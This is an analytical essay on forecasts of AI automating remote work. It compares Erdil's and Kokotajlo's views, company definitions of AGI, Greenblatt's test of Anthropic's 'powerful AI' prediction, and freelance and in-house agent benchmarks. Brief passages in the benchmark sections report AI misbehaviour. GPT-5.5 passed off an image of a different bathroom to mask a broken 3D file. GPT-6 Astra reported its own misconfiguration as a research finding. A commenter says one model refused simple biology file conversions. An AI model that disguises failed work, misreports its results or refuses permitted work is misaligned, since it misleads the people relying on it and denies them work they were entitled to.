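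The evidence on how much computation agents need is mixed. Epoch AI's calculation implied that GPT-5 used about 70 times less computation than a human brain on the software tasks it could do. Erdil could reply that these tasks were relatively easy for a machine, and that agents operating ordinary office software still take tens of minutes to complete a single workflow. A model with enough computation may also lack the ability to use it, so the computation available to AI could match that of the workforce's brains years before automation as easily as years after.

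### Broad automation or research first

Erdil thought AI's growth would eventually resume its pace, rather than peter out as the internet boom did, because AI could automate work across the whole economy. As AI takes over ordinary work, output rises, and people reinvest the proceeds in chips, data and factories, which produce more AI. GATE, the Epoch AI model, has a similar loop. The loop starts only after AI has automated much of the economy, so Erdil didn't think it could make that automation arrive much sooner.

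Erdil and Matthew Barnett, also formerly of Epoch AI, made the broader argument in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. The leading AI companies employ roughly 10,000 people. If each cost $1 million a year, an AI that replaced them all would save $10 billion, only 0.05% of the wages paid for remote work. But research is worth more than researchers' pay, because one discovery can improve every copy of a model. The argument therefore holds only if automated research can't speed up progress much on its own.

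Erdil gave several reasons to think it can't. A researcher's job is as messy as other jobs, so it should be about as hard to automate. Research also needs experiments and real-world data, and these run short if AI speeds up only the thinking. He had worked on several attempts to measure how fast AI software improves, and had come to distrust the concept. Most important advances seem to take a lot of computation to discover and to work only in very large models, so software might improve more slowly once the number of chips stopped growing.

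He admitted that these arguments were "not very strong". He defined a software-only explosion as algorithmic progress becoming ten times as fast for at least a few months in a row while the stock of chips no more than doubled. He put the chance of one in the next decade at about 10% overall, and at about 50% if his arguments failed. Together these estimates imply about an 80% chance that his arguments would hold, which is high given how weak he thought they were.

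One reader who replied to the essay basically agreed that research isn't much easier to automate than other remote work, but still expected it to come first. The reader's reasons were much the same as Kokotajlo and Lifland's, that AI companies will try to automate their own work first and have more data on it. In a debate with Erdil, which Patel (2026) published on November 27 as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo added that once research was automated, present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would "melt away relatively quickly". On this view, it would be up to automated researchers to fix a model's failures at office work.

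METR's assessment of Anthropic gives this reply some support. Erdil had expected no substantial acceleration in algorithmic progress until AI had automated much of the economy, yet METR attributed most of Anthropic's twofold speedup to AI. But the speedup was far short of tenfold, and Anthropic's stock of chips was not fixed, since its spending on compute was quadrupling each year. Erdil seems to have been wrong about when AI would start to speed up research, but he could still be right that it can't go very far without more hardware.

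### Faster and smarter than any human

Greenblatt objected that Erdil's essay compares AI with ordinary workers throughout, and that its forecast never seems to depend on AI that is much faster and smarter than any person. Greenblatt asked readers to imagine a civilization in which the smartest person was only as clever as today's median human and everyone's brain ran 50 times slower. Technology would surely advance much more slowly there, so AI that exceeded the best humans by a similar margin should make many industries advance much faster. A few hundred thousand copies running at 50 times human speed would match more than ten million workers in quantity alone, before counting the benefits of speed and intelligence.

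A defender of Erdil replied that he probably doesn't deny any of this. Erdil expects explosive growth once AI does most work, so he must think more and better labour eventually speeds up technology. But he doesn't expect the first AI that can automate remote work to be much faster or smarter than people, and he writes little in his essay about what comes afterwards.

The answer to this was that companies can choose where to use their chips. In 2025 they could already pay extra to run a model more than ten times as fast. If speed is valuable in AI research, or in any other field limited by the speed of thinking, they will use expensive fast models there long before they have enough chips to replace every accountant. By the time AI can do all remote work, it may have become superhuman through progress in those few fields. This is a real gap in Erdil's argument, because a small share of the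 chips in the right fields would be enough, without every chip being more productive than a brain. But if fast AI researchers spent most of their time waiting for experiments, companies would gain very little by paying for speed, and the outcome would again depend on how much research needs chips.

### No single Epoch view

Erdil wrote that many of his colleagues at Epoch AI expected full automation much sooner than he did, though short-timeline forecasters sometimes treat his position as Epoch's. Even Erdil and Barnett, the two advocates of broad automation, had very different timelines, and they set out to explain why in *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, an Epoch AI podcast. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, gives 30 to 35 years or more for Erdil and 10 to 15 for Barnett until AI drives substantial economic growth. Its poster had not listened to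 the recording and couldn't vouch for the summary's accuracy. If the figures are right, the two men expected very different dates despite largely agreeing on how AI would transform the economy. They differed mainly over whether acting as an agent is a far harder problem than the specialized skills AI already had.

In the same month as the multi-decade essay, Erdil, Barnett and Epoch AI co-founder Tamay Besiroglu launched the company Mechanize. Dina (2026) reports in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* that its stated mission is to automate every job. Earlier this year it raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million from backers including Patel. Mechanize builds environments in which AI agents learn by practice. Each environment has an assignment, a working codebase and a grader that checks whether the agent succeeded.

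Someone who expects full automation to take 20 years can still have reason to work on it now. If they think AI must learn each kind of work from realistic practice, they have good reason to start building the practice material. The company began with software because a program can grade code. *AI 2027* also describes AI automating coding before other office work. Payroll and negotiation are much harder to grade, and a company that wants to automate every job will have to find a way to grade them.

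In August 2026 Google was negotiating a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of Mechanize's staff and license its technology. Mechanize had set out to automate the whole economy, but Google wanted help with coding, where its models were behind. According to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider's coverage, Google completed the hiring, Besiroglu and more than ten engineers joined Google DeepMind, and Mechanize continues without them. Erdil now works at Google DeepMind too.

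### Erdil's numbers in November 2026

In the November debate, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. According to Patel's summary, he also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would occur before 2029 and produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. In the conversation itself, Erdil said "maybe 10-20%" over the next three years.

These numbers don't answer quite the same questions as those of 2025.

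| | April 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | about 2045, full automation of remote work | 2040, "full automation" |
| Intelligence explosion | about 10% | about 20%, or 10–20% |
| Period | the next ten years | before 2029, or the next three years |
| What would count | tenfold faster algorithmic progress for a few months, with chips at most doubling | AI better than any human expert, or for example ten years of progress in six months on a fixed pool of chips |

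If "full automation" still means remote work, his median date became about five years earlier over 19 months. If it now includes physical work, the shift is larger, because robots would also have to be ready by 2040.

His view of an explosion has changed more than his median. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about one percentage point a year, while 20% before 2029 is nearly ten points a year. The event he described in 2026 is also at least as demanding as the earlier one. If an explosion would quickly lead to full automation, he gives full automation a 20% chance of arriving in the next two years and only a 30% chance of arriving in the eleven years after that. This split, which the median alone doesn't show, suggests he thinks automated research will either take off soon or turn out to need so much hardware and data that full automation takes much longer.

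Patel had planned a debate but found that the two agreed on more than he expected. Both thought that a 20% chance and a 50% chance of superintelligence before 2029 called for much the same urgency, including a sensible plan. Patel's view is now nearer to Kokotajlo's. In his November essay on automating AI research, Patel wrote that AI might be only a couple of months away from matching the best human AI researchers.

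### What would count for each side

The clearest evidence for Kokotajlo's view would be research that speeds up much faster than hardware. The world's computing capacity now doubles about every nine months. If an AI company's algorithms improved as much in that time as they used to in several years, Erdil's central objection would fail, regardless of how well the company's models could do office work such as accounting. If companies handed nearly all their coding and much of their research to agents and still progressed only two or three times as fast as before, that would be good evidence that experiments and data are the real limit. Google DeepMind's October report supports this second possibility, though later remarks by the company's chief do not.

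On Erdil's curve, Nvidia's revenue growth should drop to around 70% a year by the time annual revenue reaches about $770 billion, twice its July 2026 level. If growth is still above 100% at that point, a median forecast in the 2040s will need some other justification. A sharp fall in growth would favour Erdil's view, but it would be weak evidence for or against a software-only explosion.

The price of the first real drop-in worker would also be informative. If an AI that can do a bookkeeper's job costs about as much to run as the bookkeeper, Erdil was right that AI's cost advantage shrinks on the hardest tasks, and the supply of chips will limit how fast automation proceeds. If it costs a tenth as much from the start, AI could replace remote workers even while the world's chips had far less total computing power than those workers' brains.

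Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that year's AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam and control a robot well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil's predictions could also come true if Kokotajlo is right, so a robot that folds laundry would not show which of them is right. An AI company that still needed its human researchers at the end of 2027 would be some evidence against Kokotajlo, but not strong evidence, because he thinks full automation of AI research that year is only slightly more likely than not and says it could take until 2028 or 2029.

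## Other units for AI labour, from virtual co-workers to a country of geniuses

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about roughly the same event, but many public predictions about AI labour use other units, which company leaders introduced in blog posts, interviews and product launches. Some of these units amount to less than a drop-in remote worker and others to much more, so one prediction can come true while another fails.

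### What the AI companies call it

Altman (2025), the head of OpenAI, wrote in January that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". In February he predicted that agents would eventually feel like "virtual co-workers". His example was a software agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience does, on tasks of up to a couple of days. It would need a lot of supervision and wouldn't have the biggest new ideas. He asked readers to imagine a thousand or a million of these agents, in every field of knowledge work. Aschenbrenner's remote worker is considerably more capable, since it works alone for weeks.

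The January prediction is hard to judge. A year later, the writer Cal Newport treated it as a failure in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* He recalled that OpenAI's chief product officer had given filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms as examples of what agents would do that year. Altman had written in June 2025 that agents able to do "real cognitive work" had arrived. Both men could be right, because Altman never specified how much a company's output had to change.

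Amodei's "virtual collaborator" dates from the same month as Altman's prediction. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO expects major AI breakthrough, plans to launch "virtual collaborators"* quotes his description of "an assistant in your workplace that you use personally", which writes and tests code, messages colleagues, drafts documents and checks in now and then. He suspected, but did not promise, that a very strong version would come in 2025. That May, Anthropic called its Claude 4 models "a large step toward the virtual collaborator". Nobody has defined the point at which the collaborator arrives, so a company could report steps toward it for years. Because the collaborator assists an employee, it could also succeed without replacing anyone.

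Amodei's earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes a far more capable system, which he calls powerful AI and summarizes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Each genius would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything a person working virtually can do, more skilfully than the most capable humans, and could work on a task by itself for weeks. Each would therefore be a superhuman remote worker, and there would be millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

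The population of Amodei's country of geniuses is vague. A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as 10 million people, while five million copies at a hundred times human speed would match 500 million. In January 2026 Amodei asked readers to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027. In the same passage he described AI as hundreds of times faster than people, but assumed the country would take only ten cognitive actions for every one a human takes. The exact number hardly matters to his analogy, which was meant to show why a national security adviser should worry, but it matters a lot when comparing the country with Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers.

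OpenAI's traditional definition of AGI, as quoted by TIME, is "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", with no mention of workers. This could be a harder test than automating remote work. Dingel and Neiman estimate that jobs people can do at home account for 46% of US wages, so an AI that did all of them better than people would still fall just short of "most". Altman's February post gave a looser definition, a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. He said in a footnote that he didn't mean to change the definitions that govern OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft.

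### Thresholds that forecasters use

In *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His median estimates were that AI would take ten years after AGI to actually do half of those jobs, but only four to become obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He therefore expects superhuman AI to exist before ordinary employers have finished adopting AGI.

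In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, one reader tried to turn Alexander's definition into a bet, offering to wager that employment in knowledge work wouldn't be collapsing by the end of 2027. Others replied that the definition concerns what AI could do, not what employers have it do. Alexander gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 25% chance of adoption within three years. Multiplying the two gives only about a 6% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge work by 2030.

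Another reader asked whether to count every job or every type of job, a choice that also affects estimates of how much work is remote. One reader thought Anthropic's Fable model already met the threshold, but another said it obviously didn't, because it refused even simple file conversions in biology.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a lower threshold called "Minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports that on November 25 Legg put the chance of reaching it before 2028 at over 50% and provisionally estimated it at 65%.

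The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked about AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Such an AI would have to outperform nine in ten accountants, translators, architects and so on at their own work, so falling short in a single occupation would be enough to delay the date.

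### The units compared

| Unit | What it counts | Skill level | Speed included? | Can anyone measure it today? | Who gains from using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-in remote worker | Jobs an AI can take over without changes to the work | Ordinary remote employee | No | Yes, by trying a model on real jobs | Sellers of agents, and employers comparing costs |
| Digital worker | Output equal to one person's | Enough for tasks AI can already do | Yes, as part of output | Roughly, within a factor of several hundred | Analysts who know the stock of chips |
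| Virtual collaborator | Assistants for individual employees | Not stated | No | Only through sales and usage | Anthropic, which can sell it without promising to replace staff |
| Virtual co-worker | Agents, by the thousand or million | Engineer with a few years' experience, under supervision | No | Partly, on tasks of up to two days | OpenAI, in appealing to customers and investors |
| Country of geniuses | Millions of copies of a model | Above a Nobel Prize winner in most fields | Yes, 10–100 times human speed | In parts, such as mathematics | Anthropic, in asking governments to act |
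| Alexander's AGI | Share of knowledge-work jobs AI could do | Enough to do the job | No | Not until someone lists the jobs | Forecasters who want to date ability and adoption separately |
| Minimal AGI | Cognitive abilities of one system | Typical person | No | Partly, with tests | Developers, who can reach it sooner |
| The institute's milestone | Occupations | 90th-percentile professional | No | In principle, one occupation at a time | Governments and professions planning for replacement |

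The last column is an inference from what each unit makes easier to sell or argue, and doesn't imply that anyone chose a unit in bad faith. The clearest case is the country of geniuses, a phrase Anthropic (2025) used in a March submission to the White House that also asked for tighter controls on chip exports and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. Both requests would help Anthropic compete, and they sound more urgent if millions of AI geniuses will exist soon. But the company also asked the government to build the capacity to test AI for national security risks, and accepted that developers should have to submit to such tests if evidence of critical risks emerged.

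### Different dates, and how much people really disagree

The forecasts below all come from 2026.

| Threshold | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | Legg, November | Over 50% before 2028 |
| 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Alexander, June | Median 2034 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Kokotajlo, August | Median November 2028 |
| TED-AI | Lifland, April | Median about mid-2033 |
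| Better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Superforecasters, April and May | Median 2047, if it comes this century |
| The same | Experts, April and May | Median 2050, if it comes this century |

Legg's date and the expert panel's are more than 20 years apart, but both could be right, because AI could match a typical person's cognitive abilities in 2027 while the best tenth of professionals in at least one occupation still outperformed it in 2049.

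The word "every" could account for much of the gap. Suppose there are 500 mainly non-physical occupations, AI can do none of them at first, and the share it can't do halves every three years. AI could then do 90% of them after ten years, but it would take about 27 years to get down to the last one. Two people who agreed on this curve would give dates 17 years apart if one used Alexander's 90% and the other used the institute's "every". The actual medians are 16 years apart. The three-year halving time is invented, though, and if it were one year, the definitions would explain a gap of less than six years.

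The institute's condition, by contrast, makes the median earlier. An expert who thinks there is a 20% chance that the milestone won't come this century, and gives 2050 as the median if it does, is giving only a 40% chance that it will come by 2050. The panel also answered in April and May, before the autumn's results in mathematics, so half a year of news may explain some of the gap between the panel and Legg.

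TED-AI is in most respects more demanding than Alexander's AGI, yet Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI is more than five years earlier than Alexander's for AGI. Different definitions can't explain an earlier date for a harder threshold, so most of that difference must be real disagreement. Alexander attributes some of it to a multi-step argument for why limited compute won't slow algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo's dates seem to him to depend on this argument, which he can't entirely follow, and he mostly sides with Lifland's later dates instead.

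Comparing forecasts of the same event is safer. Kokotajlo and Lifland differ by four or five years on TED-AI, and the institute's experts and superforecasters differ by three. Alexander's own median also shifts with the definition, coming about four years later for AI that outdoes the top geniuses and about ten years later for AI that has taken over half of knowledge work. In this small set of forecasts, the threshold affects the date at least as much as the forecaster does.

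### Putting "powerful AI by early 2027" to the test

Anthropic published two versions of its forecast in March 2025. In a post about its submission, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and attributed this to Amodei's essay, which had said only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. In the submission, it wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but also that it "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

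These differences affect how much a wrong forecast would count against Anthropic. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which Greenblatt wrote in the autumn of 2025, takes "we expect" to mean about a 50% chance and gives his own estimate as 6%. If powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, an observer who had trusted both equally should favour Greenblatt by 0.94 to 0.50, or nearly two to one. If Anthropic meant 25%, the ratio is only 0.94 to 0.75, or five to four. If powerful AI does arrive in time, the observer should favour Anthropic by about eight to one if it meant 50%, and by about four to one if it meant 25%. Hedged wording therefore removes most of the penalty for a wrong forecast but keeps much of the credit for a correct one.

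Greenblatt made the prediction testable by listing what powerful AI should be able to automate:

- all or virtually all AI research and development, with progress at least as fast as human researchers would make;
- virtually all the remote research work of any one company or laboratory in most scientific fields;
- the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, though not all at once, since chips might be too scarce.

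He would consider the prediction clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of this at the start of July 2027. The first item is the easiest to judge, at least for people inside AI companies.

He also wanted earlier signs, but Anthropic had published few, so he built a schedule for it. He placed powerful AI halfway between the superhuman AI researcher and the superhuman remote worker of *AI 2027*, a point the scenario reaches in September 2027. He estimated that AI in October 2025 was at the level the scenario gave for June 2025, 27 months before that point. Reaching powerful AI by March 2027 would therefore require making those 27 months of progress in 17 months, about 60% of the time.

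| Date | Speedup of research engineers | Length of task AI completes more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | a day |
| June 2026 | almost 3x | two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5x | many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | |
| Greenblatt's own forecast for December 2026 | 1.75x | nearly a day |

Greenblatt thought this schedule unlikely mainly because it required progress far faster than the trend. METR's data suggested that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 16-hour benchmark tasks half the time, and he expected it to do worse on real work inside a company. He also thought that making engineers ten times as fast would speed up AI progress by only about 70%, and that one to four years might pass between automating engineering and powerful AI. The counterargument he took most seriously was that AI could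 barely do software projects on its own 18 months earlier, so another 18 months might be enough to automate engineering fully.

Since then AI has advanced faster than he expected in several ways. He had predicted that AI companies' annual revenue would reach around $100 billion by the start of May 2027, but Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue passed that by October 2026. His schedule for Anthropic had AI doing enormous but easily checked software projects, such as rewriting a compiler from scratch, by about October or November 2026, and he has since reported that AI can often do such work. METR also estimates that Anthropic's progress has doubled, a larger increase than he thought even tenfold faster engineers would bring.

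The schedule still looks badly missed on long engineering tasks, which matter most. By September, AI was supposed to complete most engineering tasks that take a person many months. In October, OpenAI's agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help, which is short of the March marker. That figure comes from another company, but this can't explain a gap between hours and months. The evidence on how much AI speeds up engineers is less clear. The 4x speedup that Anthropic's staff reported would fall between the June and September markers, while Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x in August is close to the March marker.

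The deadline is still seven months away, and anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 should probably give the prediction more than a 6% chance. AI already meets parts of Amodei's definition of powerful AI, such as proving unsolved theorems, which it has now done many times. However, none of the six models in Hong's test met the standard for an ordinary employee. Without Greenblatt's list, Anthropic could cite the mathematics to argue that the prediction had come true, critics could cite the office work to argue that it hadn't, and neither would have to concede.

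The share of code written by AI is a precise figure, but it doesn't help much in measuring labour. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn, Greenblatt believed this hadn't happened. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, so the prediction came true at Anthropic at most about four months late. But Greenblatt points out that Anthropic's employees reported working only 20–40% faster at a time when AI was probably already writing most of the code they committed.

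Amodei's predicted date has also moved. In June 2026 he wrote that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer", which puts it about as far away as his forecast did in March 2025. If powerful AI has not arrived by the end of July 2027, the original prediction will have failed, but the new window runs until mid-2028.

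## How much remote work AI agents can do in late 2026

Several groups now test AI agents on remote work that people have been paid to do, so forecasts of an automated remote worker can be checked against results. Agents still fail at most of this work, but less often than they did a year ago.

### Freelance projects

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI run the broadest of these tests, the Remote Labor Index. Its 240 projects came mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). Each consists of a brief, the files needed for the job and the work a professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

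An agent gets the brief and the files and has to produce the finished work. Three judges then compare it with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional. The judges agreed with one another 94% of the time, perhaps partly because most failures were obvious.

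In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Those six made up only 1.2% of the total value, so Manus had succeeded mainly on cheaper work. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached about 16%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the judges had evaluated only 218 of its projects when the US government restricted access to the model. It had passed 16.1% of those, and would have scored 14.6% overall if it had failed the rest. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives 15.8%, which matches 38 passes out of 240. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are newer than all three models and would probably do better.

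Better models explain only part of the increase. In 2025 an agent spent an average of $2.34 on each project, and many sessions ended after an hour. In 2026 agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticize their drafts. They could spend up to $50 on each project, or $150 for Fable 5. If Fable 5 always spent the full $150, each accepted project would cost about $950, more than the average freelancer's price of $633. Its real costs are lower, because the testers set the limit so that most projects would finish below it, but Fable 5 may still not be much cheaper than a person.

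The 16% is not an estimate of how much remote work AI can do, because the index leans heavily towards video, 3D modelling, graphic design, game development, audio and architecture. One project is a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and an agent's performance on it is a poor guide to whether it could run a payroll. These projects also depend on looking, listening and using specialist software, all of which are difficult for agents. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing because AI could already do much of it, which makes the score lower than it would be for freelance work as a whole. But they also excluded tutoring, project management and other work that involves clients or a team, where agents might do worse.

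The projects are also easier than a job in one respect, because the brief and the files contain everything the agent needs. A remote employee often has to find out what a manager wants, or which of two spreadsheets is current.

### Failures that are harder to see

Many of the agents' failures in 2025 were crude. People judged 46% of the deliverables to be poor quality and 36% to be incomplete, and 18% contained corrupted files. One agent produced an eight-second video for a project whose client had wanted eight minutes.

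Newer AI models make mistakes that are easier to miss. GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and supply a 3D file of the design with realistic pictures of it. The 3D design was malformed, so GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a different bathroom. Nobody could discover this without opening the 3D file.

An AI judge was bad at catching such problems. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. It then passed 18.8% of Opus 4.8's work, while people had passed 8.3%, so people had rejected at least half of what it accepted. It ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could still track progress. But an employer who relied on it to check an agent's work would receive many unusable designs.

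The results also cast doubt on using time horizons outside software. Time-horizon forecasts rely on AI succeeding less often on tasks that take people longer, but on the Remote Labor Index, success didn't fall as projects got longer. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. So an AI that can handle month-long software projects could still fail at a task that takes a person in another occupation an afternoon.

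### Epoch AI tests its own jobs

Epoch AI has tried to automate its own staff's work three times in 2026. In February, senior researcher Anson Ho picked three tasks from his job that he expected to be hard for AI. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how agents failed all three tasks and gives Ho's forecast of when they would succeed.

| Task | Best attempt | 50% chance of success by |
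|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web version of GATE, Epoch AI's economic model | A working site with wrong results and missing features | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article from survey data | Still stilted and inaccurate after two rounds of comments | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch AI's website | Copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

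Ho thought the web tool would take a person several days, while publishing an article takes him about two hours, but he expected AI to manage the web tool first. He gave AI only a 5–10% chance of completing each task by the end of 2026.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger test in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. According to Stewart, each model got its own workspace and Google account and about as much background as a new hire. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. This is closer to the drop-in standard than a freelance project is, though the models didn't have to work with colleagues or stay in the job for weeks.

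Hong and her colleagues graded the results against a list of what they would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, but a person who submitted work of that standard would have had to revise it. The best models did well at coding and data analysis and worse where they had to use judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported this as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 studied many of Epoch AI's graphics but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

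The October score can't be compared directly with February's three failures because the tasks and grading differed, but there are signs of progress. In February, Claude's first draft of the newsletter article had no graphs. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and partly automated it in its daily work. Dropping tasks that AI can already do lowers the average score, as excluding content writing does in the Remote Labor Index, so both tests understate how much AI can do.

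On November 17, Hong reported that none of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard. Days earlier, Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, as Stewart noted. Most of the benchmarks behind such indexes use tasks that are easy to grade, so a model can set a record and still fail the kind of work Hong tested.

Models also score low on tests of other office work. Artificial Analysis tests whether models can sort through thousands of messy files and balance the demands of different people in an organization. In June, Fable 5 scored highest but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* uses 50 professional tax assignments, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of its attempts. Surge AI designed this test itself and sells data to AI developers. Still, tax work needs no 3D software, so the many design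 projects in the Remote Labor Index are not the only reason models score low on it.

### How AI 2027 has held up

In August 2026, AI Futures Project graded the *AI 2027* scenario's dated predictions about many other developments. It found that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it counted and how it combined them. At 75%, events that take a year in the scenario would take 16 months in reality.

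The measures included how much AI speeds up AI research and how prominent AI is in public opinion. The group left out benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and compute predictions for late 2025, which were old by then. It also left out the computing budget of the scenario's leading Chinese company, for which the group had too little data.

The group thought the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate. Chinese models were about four months behind the best American ones, close to the scenario's six months. The mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", was much less accurate, since China did not appear to have consolidated its AI projects or made computing power a much higher priority. The biggest error was about public opinion, where the group's chosen survey showed no rise in AI's prominence, although the group suspects the survey was a bad measure. In the scenario, OpenBrain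 can defend itself against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. The group doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI deserved the same security rating, because neither company is yet secure against its own AI agents.

AI's contribution to research was much further behind the scenario's schedule than the other measures, partly because the group now thinks it overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. By November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, the group considered the same measure five months ahead of schedule. A measure that changes this much in three months is a weak basis for judging the pace of progress. The group also chose the measures and graded its own forecasts, though it published its mistakes.

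The grade is weak evidence about ordinary remote work. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain doesn't release its cheap remote worker until July 2027, 27 months after the scenario's publication. At 70–90% of the scenario's pace, the release would come between October 2027 and June 2028. The failures at Epoch AI in 2026 are therefore no evidence against the scenario.

### Coding first, or a late jump?

AI is much further ahead in software than in most other remote work. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) found that AI can rebuild entire programs without seeing the original code. AI has also solved famous problems in mathematics, but the best models still can't reliably design a chart for a newsletter. This unevenness fits forecasts in which AI automates coding first, and fits poorly with those in which AI becomes able to do every remote job at about the same time.

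Agents that code well can't yet do research independently. OpenAI's agents finish only about a third of the company's longer research tasks unaided. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement that method did.

AI agents' abilities are uneven even among technical subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record score of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software, behind Fable 5.1. The six-point gap between the model's two scores equals about five months of progress at the recent rate of about 15 points a year.

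Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, has a more favourable view of the same generation of models. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, which he defines as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. He excludes dealing with other people, and points out that most jobs involve much more than using a computer. Mollick and Hong could both be right, because a model can match experts at most tasks and still fail at enough others to be a poor employee.

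Scores on general work are also rising fast. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the odds of passing a Remote Labor Index project (passes divided by failures) rose about sevenfold. If the odds kept rising at that pace, the pass rate would reach 58% by spring 2027 and 91% around the end of that year. This extrapolation uses only two data points, and the later one benefited from bigger budgets and better software. Progress in a strategy video game also suggests that agents are getting better at using computers. Stewart reports that in six months the best models went from struggling to finish Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty.

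Steady improvement in a model could produce a sudden jump in how much of its work employers accept. Suppose an employer accepts work only if it meets all ten requirements on a list, and the model's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others.

| Chance of meeting each item | Work that meets all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a model's pass rate on each item rose from 80% to 95%, it would go from failing nearly all of its work to passing more than half. Agents might therefore seem useless for most jobs until shortly before they could do them, which would partly support Aschenbrenner's "sonic boom" prediction.

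However, some items are easier than others, and Hong and colleagues warn that models may be meeting the easier ones, such as proposing promising research directions, while failing to plan a usable experiment. If the last few items all require judgement, models could meet the others almost every time and still fail the task. Agents have also succeeded at different kinds of work at different times. In 2025 they could already edit some audio and produce simple data visualizations to a professional standard, but Epoch AI didn't hand over its basic charts to agents until 2026.

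Later rounds of Epoch AI's test could help settle the question. If agents began to pass the tasks in graphic design, data tools and research planning within a few months of one another, that would look like the arrival of a general worker. If Epoch AI instead kept dropping tasks one at a time as agents mastered them, its staff would gradually hand over more of their work, but no model would ever be able to replace one of them overnight.
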